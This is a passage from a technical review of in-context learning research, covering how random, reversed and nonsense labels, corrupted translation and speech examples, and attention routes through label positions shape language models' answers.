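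With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Eight demonstrations were enough to put the smallest GPT-3 model about 10 points above chance and the smallest OPT model about 5 points above it. With abstract labels, extra demonstrations helped small models little but large models a lot. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with correct, ordinary ones. At 32, the largest models did better with consistent but meaningless labels than with meaningful labels assigned at random.

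Recognition may keep improving with model size even though the results for random labels stay flat. A model that learns from the pairs will also learn from wrong ones, so random labels could hurt a large model more and cancel out the gain from better recognition.

Abstract labels also have a limitation, because a model that can already tell praise from criticism only needs to learn which number stands for which. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that mapping the examples back to known concepts could count as an advanced form of recognition. In their results, accuracy with abstract labels rose less steeply for language inference, where a model judges how one sentence relates to another, than for the easier task of classifying sentiment.

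Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed the two abilities through pretraining. They found that the abilities compete, and that the model's in-context learning is worse when the competition is stronger.

### Measuring confidence as well as accuracy

In a two-label task, accuracy stays the same if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, but the log-probability drops by 0.46 nats. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore measured log-likelihood and entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with every number of demonstrations from zero to as many as fit in the prompt. This took little compute because one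 run over a long prompt gives a prediction at each label, based on the demonstrations before it.

Random labels almost always lowered the log-likelihood of the correct label when a model could do the task at all. For LLaMA-2-70B, the drop was 0.51 nats on film reviews, which cuts the typical probability of the correct label by 40%. It was 0.80 nats on news topics but only 0.04 on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The drops grew with the number of demonstrations and tended to be greater in larger models. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues found so little effect partly because they used accuracy-type scores, mostly smaller models, and only 16 demonstrations in most tests.

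The toy Bayesian learner from the first section would not lose confidence like this on a familiar task. A learner that also allowed for a task with random labels would become less certain as errors accumulated. Kossen and colleagues suggest that capable models may do something similar, detecting that the answers are random and imitating the randomness.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether models could learn a mapping that could not have been in their pretraining data. They used private messages between two members of the team, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. All the models except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat chance, so they must have learned something about the two writing styles from the example pairs.

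In the same experiments, models given reversed labels, and this time scored against the reversed rule, did better than chance but remained less certain than with ordinary labels. As demonstrations were added, the gap levelled off instead of closing. Telling the model that the labels were reversed helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many. When the labels were "A" and "B", models learned either assignment equally easily, more slowly than with ordinary labels but faster than with reversed ones.

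Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining. They dispute Wei and colleagues' claims that large models can override these preferences and that small models don't respond to reversed labels. The two groups disagree partly because they use different criteria for overriding. A model can meet Wei and colleagues' criterion by giving the reversed answer on most items, even if it is less confident in that answer than it would be in an ordinary one. Kossen and colleagues also extrapolate when they claim the limit is permanent, because the models' prompts had no room for more demonstrations.

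The order of the examples also matters. When the labels switched from ordinary to reversed halfway through the prompt, or the other way round, the models leaned towards the later rule, even though they had seen equal numbers of examples of both. The order would make no difference to the Bayesian learner in the first section.

### Reversed labels in newer models

Small models respond to reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored answers against the reversed rule and found that every model it tested improved with demonstrations, including three with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. Some of these were state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Models with attention improved the most.

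*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting that eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never overrode the labels' usual meanings. But its measure counts an answer as an override only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible. The paper's other results show that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct partly followed the reversed labels. After eight reversed demonstrations, it gave the reversed answer on 52.6% of film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 47.4%, even though the prompt also told it to classify each review by its sentiment. Wei and colleagues used four times as many demonstrations for a two-label task.

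More demonstrations may make a model more likely to give the reversed label. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fitted a belief-updating model to a language model's behaviour on financial news with reversed labels. The fitted model's predictions for held-out cases correlated at 0.96 with the measured probability of the reversed label. The language model needed many more demonstrations to reverse labels than to adopt a persona.

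Larger models still seem to follow reversed labels better. Gao and Gao found that, within one model family, the margin in favour of the reversed label rose between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so the trend also appears below PaLM's scale. The task matters too. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested whether models could say if a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Demonstrations alone worked very poorly on this task, and fine-tuning worked much better.

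*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports an experiment on two larger recent models that did not use familiar text tasks. The researchers disturbed a model's activations, either by setting some to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise, and taught the model to name the disturbance. After one example, Qwen3-32B learned better with the correct names than with swapped ones. Gemma4-31B showed the same pattern more weakly, even though without examples it had shown no preference for the correct names.

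The evidence now favours a gradual trade-off over a threshold in model size. Demonstrations can shift answers away from a label's usual meaning even in models with just over a billion parameters, and the effect grows with the number of demonstrations and usually with model size. It is still unclear whether any number of demonstrations can completely remove the preference for the usual meaning. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

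### Attention heads for recognition and learning

If recognition and learning are distinct abilities, different parts of a model might carry them out. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialise in one or the other. Each word in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the model scores a word by multiplying that vector with its final state. Heads add their outputs to this state, so a head's direct contribution to each label is easy to calculate. For a head with output a at the last position, Yang and colleagues define two scores:

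```
recognition score  =  length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors
learning score     =  average of a · (correct label vector − wrong label vector)  /  recognition score
```

Heads with high recognition scores push the model towards or away from the label words in general, while heads with high learning scores mainly separate the correct label from the wrong ones.

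Yang and colleagues then removed the top 3% of each kind of head, mostly in Llama3-8B with eight demonstrations, and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were among the demonstrated labels fell from almost 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, this share fell by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30 points.

Changes to the prompt had matching effects. Scrambling the letters of the example inputs left no usable mapping, so the learning heads became almost irrelevant, but removing the recognition heads still greatly hurt performance. The recognition heads overlapped considerably with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. This fits a process in which the model takes the list of possible answers from the output positions.

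The scores do not fully justify the heads' names. A head that raises "positive" above "negative" purely because of pretraining would get a high learning score despite learning nothing from the demonstrations. Replacing the labels with arbitrary tokens also made the recognition heads matter much less. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the changed label space, but it suggests that some of these heads promote particular kinds of label word rather than simply picking up whatever labels the prompt contains.

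Yang and colleagues also added the summed outputs of the recognition heads to the model's state on prompts with no demonstrations. This brought accuracy close to the level with demonstrations. So for these classification tasks, the model could already work out the answer and mainly lacked information about which words to answer with.

### Inferring the answer before choosing the label

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) tested this division more directly in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*. They propose that a model first infers the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, then verbalizes it by converting it into one of the demonstrated labels.

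Their experiment uses two prompts for the same language-inference task. One has the labels "true" and "false", and the other uses "cat" for true and "dog" for false. Each ends with a different query. Suppose the correct answers are "true" in the first prompt and "dog" in the second. Tao and colleagues take the state at the last token of the first prompt and insert it at the same layer in the second. If the state holds an answer that has not yet become a word, the second run should give the first query's answer in its own vocabulary, which is "cat". Neither prompt would produce that answer without the swap. In Gemma-7B, the result depended on the layer:

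| Layer of the swap | Most common answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | "dog" | the state does not yet hold a usable answer |
| 18–20 | "cat" | it holds the answer but not the label word |
| 21–27 | "true" | it already holds the label word |

In the middle layers, the swap produced the predicted answer at least 70% of the time for nearly all the label pairs. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other models, the largest of them Llama-3.1-70B, and on sentiment and news topics. With four news topics the results were less clear-cut, and the model sometimes wrongly answered "science" or "politics", which were not labels in either prompt but had roughly the right meaning.

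The inserted state might carry only the content of the first query, and the model might solve the task only in the second run. To check this, Tao and colleagues used first prompts that demonstrated other tasks on the same sentence pairs, such as detecting negation. The second prompt always demonstrated language inference, so the other task's answer could not have come from it. In all but one case, swaps still produced that answer more often than chance, although the rates varied a lot between tasks. Tao and colleagues treat this as weaker, supporting evidence. They also mostly left out settings where the model's accuracy was below 70%, so the two-step account applies to tasks the model does well.

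This helps explain how large models can do so well with "foo" and "bar". If they can work out the sentiment as usual, they only have to learn what to call it from the 16 examples. They still need to see inputs paired with labels, because neither the inputs alone nor a list of the labels shows that "bar" means praise.

### Repeating one label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied what happens when none of the demonstrated labels is the correct answer. In the main task, the model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". Liu tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using eight demonstrations per prompt. When all eight labels were "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 0% or 1% in five models and 12% in the sixth. Accuracy on descriptions of cats was similarly low when all eight labels were "dog".

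Prompts with balanced labels gave 51% to 86% accuracy on the same items. The low end is about chance, and some models' results varied widely between prompts. Without demonstrations, the three models for which Liu reports accuracy scored 90% to 100%, so the balanced examples had made them worse. The gap between balanced and repeated labels is therefore not always a drop from good performance. The collapse is clearer on other tasks, such as sentiment, where Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B went from perfect accuracy with balanced labels to 0% with one repeated label.

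One correct "dog" example placed just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. This effect of position could explain the modest control results, because a model that mostly repeats the latest label will score about 50% on dogs if half of the balanced prompts end with "dog".

Liu then replaced the labels with nonsense words. When every example was labeled "foo", the four models tested gave "foo" a probability above 92%. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, the models gave those five a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu infers that a model treats the labels in its examples as the complete list of possible answers, whatever they mean.

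The outputs in the examples also set the form of the answer. When the labels were "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that the models began their answers with "very" was 0.74 to 0.98, compared with less than 0.001 without examples. This happened whether the examples were mostly positive, mostly negative or balanced.

### Whether the nonsense labels contradict the Bayesian account

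Liu accepts that the effect of repeating a label fits the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, since eight identical answers are strong evidence for a task with only one answer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" to 0% with eight "cat" labels. This sudden change also fits the account, because a single "dog" rules out the task in which the answer is always "cat".

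Liu argues that the mixed nonsense labels are different. They match no coherent concept, so a Bayesian learner should treat them as uninformative and go back to sensible answers. But the models did not give "dog" a high probability to begin with. In a version of the task with four animals, Liu reports these probabilities for the correct answer "dog":

| Demonstrations | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
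|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| balanced labels | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |
| all labelled "cat" | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| only "cat", "bird" and "fish" | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |

Without demonstrations, a base model gives "dog" a probability of at most 0.2%, because nothing indicates that the answer should be a one-word animal name. The high zero-shot accuracy means only that "dog" was more likely than "cat". A learner that ignored the nonsense labels would also give "dog" a probability of about 0.2% or less, so a probability this low can't be evidence against the Bayesian account.

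The concentration on the nonsense words does need explaining, and a Bayesian learner can explain it if it considers the possibility that answers come from the labels shown. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) uses Dirichlet distributions, a standard tool for learning the frequencies of categories, to argue that models' adaptation to reversed and unrelated labels is consistent with Bayesian updating. A version that also allows for unseen labels predicts the next label as follows:

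```
p(next label is w)  =  [ times w has appeared + α × p₀(w) ] / (n + α)
```

Here n is the number of labels so far, p₀(w) is the probability of w before any labels, and α controls how readily the learner expects new labels. With five different words among eight labels, the value of α that makes the prompt most likely is about 4.7. The words already shown then receive 8/12.7, or 63%, of the probability, which is within Liu's range of 42% to 67%. "Dog" keeps about 37% of its original probability, so it stays below 0.2%. With eight identical labels, that value of α is close to zero, and nearly all the probability goes to the repeated label, as Liu also observed.

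This calculation shows only that the results are compatible with Bayesian inference, and it leaves out order, which mattered a lot in Liu's experiments. Liu's argument works against a learner whose only hypotheses are meaningful tasks, such as naming animals. But ordinary text contains many lists and tables in which the same few entries recur, so there is little reason to exclude the other hypothesis.

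The table also shows that models don't always treat the labels shown as a complete list of possible answers. When the demonstrations used only "cat", "bird" and "fish", two of the three models still gave "dog" a probability of 35% or 41%, more than a hundred times its level without demonstrations. Even eight "cat" labels raised the probability of "dog" slightly. Showing the names of some animals makes the names of others more likely, as one would expect if meaningful labels, unlike nonsense words, are evidence about the kind of answer the task requires.

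Liu also argues from the model's internal steps. When the answer is read out at intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the model favours "dog" over "cat", but it loses this preference in later layers. Liu uses patching to identify the layers responsible and argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian account describes only the final probabilities, not how the model computes them. In the experiments of Tao and colleagues, too, an answer with the right meaning comes before the choice of label word. The loss is also not specific to repeated labels, since the accuracy of Liu's readout fell with balanced labels too, from about 100% in the middle layers to 49% near the end.

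### One example with the answers listed

A prompt with a single demonstration shows only one label. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested such prompts on language inference with five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. They varied whether the correctly labelled example showed entailment (the second sentence follows from the first) or another relation. The prompt also stated the question and listed the possible answers.

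With the answers listed, a single label did not generally cause the kind of collapse Liu found. Llama-3.1-8B did better on all three datasets with one entailment example than with none. On QNLI, a dataset of questions and possible answers, its F1 score rose from 0.771 to 0.822. It never did better with more examples than with one. In most of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, an entailment example gave the best one-shot result, and its advantage over the other labels was statistically significant in six. Mistral-7B showed no significant effect.

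Some models did become heavily biased. On MNLI, which has three equally common labels, Phi-4-mini gave almost every item the same answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, the total variation distance between the distribution of its answers and the true distribution rose from 0.260 without an example to 0.607 after a neutral example. The distance would be 0.667 if the model always gave the same answer.

Dikaios and colleagues suggest that entailment examples contain more useful information, but they don't know why the effect occurs. The label word and the sentences changed together in their experiment, so either could be responsible. Testing the same sentence pair with each of the three labels would help separate their effects, although two of the labels would be wrong.

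## Changing one side of the examples in translation and speech tasks

A translation shows a model much more than a classification label does, since a label shows little beyond the answer itself. The German sentence in an English-to-German example shows that the answer should be in German, about as long as the input, in a similar style and in normal word order. It shows this even if it translates a different English sentence. Translation also has no small set of labels from which to draw wrong answers at random, so researchers who study it have usually damaged one side of each example and left the other intact.

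### Jumbling the source or the target

In translation the input is called the source and the output the target. Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023), in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, started from good example pairs and altered them in four ways, illustrated here with an invented pair:

| Version | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| intact | The dog sleeps under the table. | Der Hund schläft unter dem Tisch. |
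| jumbled source | table The under dog sleeps the | Der Hund schläft unter dem Tisch. |
| jumbled target | The dog sleeps under the table. | unter Der Tisch schläft dem Hund |
| reversed target | The dog sleeps under the table. | Tisch dem unter schläft Hund Der |
| shuffled targets | The dog sleeps under the table. | the German sentence from another example |

Raunak and colleagues mainly tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on news translation between English and German and between English and Russian, in both directions. Each test used 100 sentences and up to eight examples. They scored the translations with COMET-QE, a neural network that compares a translation with its source and doesn't need a human translation. COMET-QE gives high scores to a model that just copies the source, so they counted any answer in the source language as empty.

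Jumbling the sources made little or no difference in any of the four translation directions, but jumbling the targets lowered quality sharply, and the damage grew with the number of examples. Jumbled or reversed targets could make the translations much worse than giving no examples. The later model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 34.21 from English to German with intact examples, 35.20 with jumbled sources and 25.45 with jumbled targets. A second version of that model and a second quality metric gave the same pattern.

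Shuffling the targets keeps both sides fluent and breaks only their pairing. This also hurt performance, and the harm grew as examples were added. Raunak and colleagues therefore rank the output text as the most important signal, the mapping between inputs and outputs second, and the input text a distant third.

The experiment does not fully support ranking inputs so low. A jumbled English sentence keeps its language, subject and words, and a reader could still match most of the words to their German counterparts. Min and colleagues made a more drastic change by using unrelated sentences as inputs, and this lowered classification scores.

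The harm from jumbled targets also has a simple explanation. A model that imitates the outputs in its examples will write jumbled German. Jumbled sources don't cause this problem because the model never has to write a source sentence. The asymmetry therefore shows that models copy the form of the outputs, but it doesn't show that they rely on the outputs to identify the task as translation.

### Adding output text without any inputs

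Raunak and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding output text to a prompt that had no examples. In their method, Zero-Shot-Context, the model first generates some text that shows what the output should look like. The prompt for the translation then includes this text. A simpler variant uses a random sentence in the target language instead. These are the COMET-QE scores for text-davinci-002:

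| Prompt | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| no examples | 32.29 | 35.39 |
| one random target-language sentence | 36.10 | 37.86 |
| Zero-Shot-Context | 37.65 | 40.67 |
| one full example | 39.92 | 37.92 |
| four full examples | 40.36 | 39.25 |

For Russian, one random Russian sentence was almost as useful as a complete example, while for German, a random German sentence was half as useful. An output alone can therefore provide much of the benefit of a complete example.

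Part of this benefit probably comes just from getting the model to answer in the right language. Models without examples often answer in the wrong one, and Raunak and colleagues found that Zero-Shot-Context made this much less common. The improvement is also hard to see on BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. BLEU rose from 22.6 to 23.1 for German but fell from 19.8 to 18.8 for Russian. Raunak and colleagues point to the known weaknesses of BLEU, and one full German example didn't raise the BLEU score.

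### Examples from a different source language

*An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (Chitale, Gala and Dabre, 2024) extended these tests to six open models with about 7 billion parameters and to complete test sets in European and Indian languages. Its edits imitate ordinary errors, such as garbled characters, words split or merged as if by a faulty scanner, and repeated or misplaced words.

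Damaging the targets again generally reduced translation quality more than damaging the sources, but BLOOMZ and ALMA, fine-tuned versions of BLOOM and Llama 2, were also sensitive to damaged sources. Llama 2 often translated better with damaged examples, whichever side the damage was on. Chitale and colleagues suggest that the noise can act as regularisation. If errors can raise scores, a change in score is an unreliable measure of how much information one side of an example carries.

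They also tested examples with the right target language but the wrong source language. For translation from Marathi into Tamil, for instance, the prompt contained translations into Tamil from Hindi, English or Bengali. The choice of source language made only a marginal difference for most models. Llama 2 did better when the examples used the same script as the query than when they were in English, and BLOOMZ did better with a randomly chosen source language than with the correct one.

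English–Tamil examples contain no information about what Marathi words mean, so the models must have known that from pretraining. But the inputs could still have helped, because each Tamil sentence was a correct translation of the English sentence next to it, which shows that the output should preserve the input's meaning. The instruction also named the target language. The experiment therefore shows that the examples can work without the right source language, but leaves open whether they can work without any source sentences.

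The same models did rely on the pairing when the examples contained an answer they could copy. In another experiment, one example translated a sentence into English and the next translated the English into the target language. The query then asked for a direct translation of the original sentence. The BLOOM models and ALMA copied heavily from these examples, and a wrong final translation easily misled them.

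### Attribution gives the source more weight

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It leaves the examples unchanged and uses a method called ALTI to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributes to the translation. For each layer, ALTI estimates how much the state at each position draws on every earlier position. Multiplying these estimates across the layers traces the final output back to the prompt tokens. In Llama 2 and two models adapted for translation, the source of each example contributed more than its target, whether the translation was into or out of English.

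This is compatible with the jumbling results. A jumbled source contains the same words, so the model could rely on it heavily and still perform almost as well. ALTI also attributes information to the token it came from, even when the model reads it from a later position. Target positions could therefore carry much of the information that ALTI attributes to the source.

Order may matter too, since the source comes first in each pair and Zaranis and colleagues found that earlier examples contributed more than later ones. But position can't be the only factor, because a task description at the very start of the prompt contributed little.

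### Shuffling the labels of audio clips

Speech tasks let researchers compare small and large output spaces within the same model. Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, studied models that take audio as well as text. In their strictest setting, the prompt contains audio clips with their outputs, followed by a new clip, with no instruction. The model has to infer whether to transcribe the speech, name the speaker's emotion (four options) or name the speaker's gender (two options). It also has to infer the output format, such as all capitals.

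For two of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, they shuffled the outputs so that each clip came with the output of another clip. With one to eight examples, the effects were:

| Task | Possible outputs | Effect of shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| transcription | any sentence | noticeably more word errors in both models |
| emotion | 4 | accuracy about the same |
| gender | 2 | lower accuracy only for Qwen2.5-Omni, with larger numbers of examples |

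Shuffling did not affect how often the models used the demonstrated format. With the original outputs and no instruction, Qwen2.5-Omni used it in 89% of its answers on average, and Phi-4-Multimodal in 97%.

Piao and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the output space. A few emotion words identify both the question and the permitted answers, whichever clips they accompany. A sentence that nobody speaks in the clip could be a reply, a description or a continuation, so it doesn't identify the task. The log odds from the first section lead to the same explanation. A wrong emotion label is unlikely but still possible under the emotion task, whereas a completely different sentence is close to impossible under transcription, so each mismatched transcript is strong evidence *against* the task it is meant to demonstrate. Shuffling also leaves more examples correct when there are few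 possible labels. About half of the gender labels and a quarter of the emotion labels will still be right if the labels are balanced.

Across all six models, correct examples improved the format of the answers but generally not task performance. Shuffling therefore had little benefit to remove, so the stable emotion scores don't prove that the models ignore the pairing.

A second experiment blocked attention to either the audio or the outputs of all the examples. Blocking the labels reduced accuracy on emotion and gender to nearly zero. Guessing between two genders would give about 50%, so the models had evidently stopped answering with the expected words. Blocking the audio reduced accuracy less. Phi-4-Multimodal lost only a little, while Qwen2.5-Omni lost more and failed on gender. For transcription, blocking either side greatly increased errors.

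The block on audio applied at every layer and to every later position, including the label positions, so the states there could not contain any information from the example clips. The label text alone was enough for Phi-4-Multimodal to keep most of its accuracy on emotion and gender. Few experiments separate the output text from the output position this cleanly.

Correct transcripts can also do more than identify the task. In *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* (2025), pairs of clips and transcripts reduced word errors by an average of 19.7% compared with no examples. The first pair helped most, and the improvement levelled off after six to ten pairs. The paper attributes the improvement to the model adapting to speakers and language varieties, which depends on hearing how particular words sound. Piao and colleagues took their speech examples from a different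 collection than the test clips, which may be why they saw no such gain.

### Languages the model does not know well

A model that can already translate English into German needs little from its examples beyond the target language and the format. This is task recognition, and it could explain why damaged sources did so little harm. A model that doesn't know the vocabulary can't learn what each word means from a sample of the target language alone.

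In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) tested this with Javanese and Sundanese, which language models know less well. They gave two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, prompts of up to about a million tokens. Some prompts contained only text in Javanese or Sundanese, either crawled from the web or written as instructions with answers. Others contained sentences in these languages paired with their English equivalents. The table shows the largest gain over a prompt without examples, in points on chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the characters and words it shares with a reference translation.

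| Model and direction | Web text | Instructions | Pairs with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English to Javanese | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, English to Sundanese | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen, Javanese to English | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen, Sundanese to English | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Nemotron, English to Javanese | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Nemotron, English to Sundanese | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Nemotron, Javanese to English | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
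| Nemotron, Sundanese to English | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

For translation out of English, the text in Javanese or Sundanese is output text without inputs, much like the random German sentence in the earlier experiment. It hardly helped Qwen, while pairs clearly helped, even though only about half of their tokens were in the target language. For translation into English, the same text is input text, and it helped Qwen much more. Nemotron benefited about equally in both directions, and instructions in the target language gave it much of the benefit of pairs. Salim and colleagues conclude that the presentation of the text matters as well as its language. All the gains are small, and both models could already translate these languages to some extent.

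In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared examples for translating Manchu, a critically endangered language of Northeast China, into English. GPT-4o had a BLEU score of 3.10 when the prompt only split the words into their parts. Adding dictionary entries raised the score to 7.55. Ten random sentence pairs brought it to only 7.66, while ten pairs similar to the query brought it to 8.84. The random pairs showed the output language and format equally well, so the extra benefit must have come from the content of the similar pairs. The outputs alone could add little information because the target was English and the prompt stated the task.

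Pei and colleagues tested whether the models already knew Manchu by replacing every letter of the Manchu text with another, so that "amban" became "encep". They changed the dictionary and the examples in the same way. Most models did only slightly worse, which means they were getting most of the vocabulary from the prompt.

Translation from constructed languages also depends on pairings. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of word translations with each sentence they had to translate into English. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised chrF++ by an average of 9.8 points for languages with invented vocabularies, such as Klingon, and 5.1 points for languages that borrow from natural ones, such as Interlingua. OLMo-2-13B gained 8.2 and 6.2 points. Word lists also pair inputs with outputs, and they helped more with the languages the models knew less about.

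Grammar descriptions are a poor substitute for paired examples in most of these tests. They hardly helped with Manchu, and they contributed the least of any prompt component when *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) removed the components one at a time. Models can learn a mapping from a small enough set of explicit rules. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) gave GPT-5 complete grammars and vocabularies for pairs of invented languages, without example translations. It was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew. They also found that scores based on overlapping text, such as BLEU and chrF++, greatly overstated how many translations were exactly right.

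Output text alone can still help with an unfamiliar language when the model lacks knowledge about the output. In Li and Niehues (2025), *In-context Language Learning for Endangered Languages in Speech Recognition*, relevant text samples improved speech recognition in four languages that the models had not been trained on. A recogniser has to choose between transcripts that sound alike, and text samples can show which words and spellings are likely.

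Raunak and colleagues jumbled one side of the example pairs for German, but none of these studies does the same with a language unfamiliar to the model. Pei and colleagues' letter substitution would make this possible. A model translating from English into the altered Manchu would need the English side of each example to learn what the new words mean.

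## Tracing how examples reach the answer in Gemma-2

Jumbling the outputs of the examples lowers translation quality, but this doesn't show how information from an example reaches the answer. To find out, researchers measure or cut the attention links between positions.

### Label words as anchors

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that information from the examples reaches the answer through the labels. In early layers, information moves to each label position from the example text before it. In later layers, it moves from the label positions to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. They tested this on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) with four classification datasets and one demonstration per class.

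They first estimated how much each attention link matters:

```
saliency(j → i)  =  | Σ over heads  attention weight × ∂loss/∂(attention weight) |
```

This score approximates how much the loss would change if the link from position j to position i disappeared. In early layers, the links from example text to labels scored high. In later layers, the links from labels to the last position scored highest.

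Wang and colleagues then stopped the label positions from attending to anything before them. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed many of the model's answers. Blocking it in the last five layers made little difference, and neither did blocking randomly chosen other words in the same way. The evidence for the later step is only a correlation. The more the last position attended to a label in the later layers, the more likely the model was to answer with that label.

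Their most informative test was meant to speed models up. They saved the states at the label and formatting positions (words such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:"), discarded the rest of the demonstrations, and let the query attend only to those states. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| What the query can attend to | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| full demonstrations | 51.9 | 56.8 |
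| saved states of labels and formatting | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| text of labels and formatting, without the inputs | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| saved states of formatting and random other words | 40.0 | 31.5 |
| the best of 20 such random sets | 41.7 | 52.3 |

The second and third rows contain the same words and differ only in that the saved states come from a run in which the model also processed the example inputs. This raises GPT-J's score by almost 15 points. The output position therefore holds useful information that is not in the output text.

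The table also shows that positions other than the labels can do this, since the best random set came within about 3 points of the labels in GPT-J. The label states were not enough by themselves, because without the formatting the model ranked common words like "the" above all of the labels.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, added an intermediate step. In their account, the model first summarises each input at the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:". It then copies the summary into the label position. Finally, at the last position, it finds labels whose inputs resemble the query and copies them.

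They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six classification datasets. The states at the colon matched the output of a separate sentence encoder better than the states at other tokens did. A simple classifier trained on the colon states to predict the correct label also worked on the label states, even where the prompt showed a wrong label. The label position thus held both the label and a description of the input, which the models copied there whether or not the two agreed.

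Because probing is weak evidence on its own, Cho and colleagues also cut the links. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, which scored 68.6% with all links intact:

| Link cut in every layer | Accuracy lost (points) | Lost by cutting as many random links |
|---|---|---|
| example text to the token before its label | 30.6 | 1.6 |
| query text to the last token | 28.4 | 0.6 |
| token before the label to the label | 3.4 | 0.2 |
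| labels to the last token | 10.2 | 0.1 |

Leaving out the demonstrations lowers the score by 17.9 points. Cutting the links from the labels to the last token lowers it by only 10.2, though the two losses should be about equal if everything useful passed through the labels. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model also uses other routes in parallel. The small loss in the third row also suggests that the summary at the colon isn't the label's main source of information about the input.

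### Keeping one route and cutting the rest

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) instead tested which links are sufficient. They kept a few links, cut all the others, and measured how much of the model's accuracy remained. They used Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

The five tasks are copying a word, capitalizing it, giving the past tense of a verb, naming a country's capital, and naming an athlete's sport. All have short answers and clear rules. Each prompt has three or ten examples, with a tab between input and output and a line break after each pair. The tab after the query is the final separator, where the model predicts its answer.

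To cut the link from position A to position B, Bakalova and colleagues also run the model on a corrupted prompt in which random words replace all the inputs and outputs. When B attends to A, it receives A's keys and values from the corrupted run, in every layer and attention head at once. Other positions still receive A's normal keys and values. The corrupted prompt has the same tabs, line breaks and number of tokens in each word, so the cut removes the content of the examples but keeps their layout.

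In the simplest route, which resembles the anchor proposal, each output position can attend to its own input, and the final separator can attend to the outputs and the query. Examples cannot receive information from each other.

In the 2-billion-parameter model, this simple route kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on copying, past tense and sports, but less than 60% on capitals and capitalization. Bakalova and colleagues then added links between examples until they had recovered about 90% of the full model's accuracy. Each cell in the table lists the percent accuracy with ten examples for the full model, the simple route, and the simple route with the added links.

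| Task | Added links | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying | none | 100, 96 | 100, 100 | 100, 99 |
| past tense | neighbours | 99, 93, 94 | 100, 84, 98 | 100, 88, 98 |
| athlete's sport | neighbours | 91, 80, 87 | 96, 85, 93 | 97, 86, 94 |
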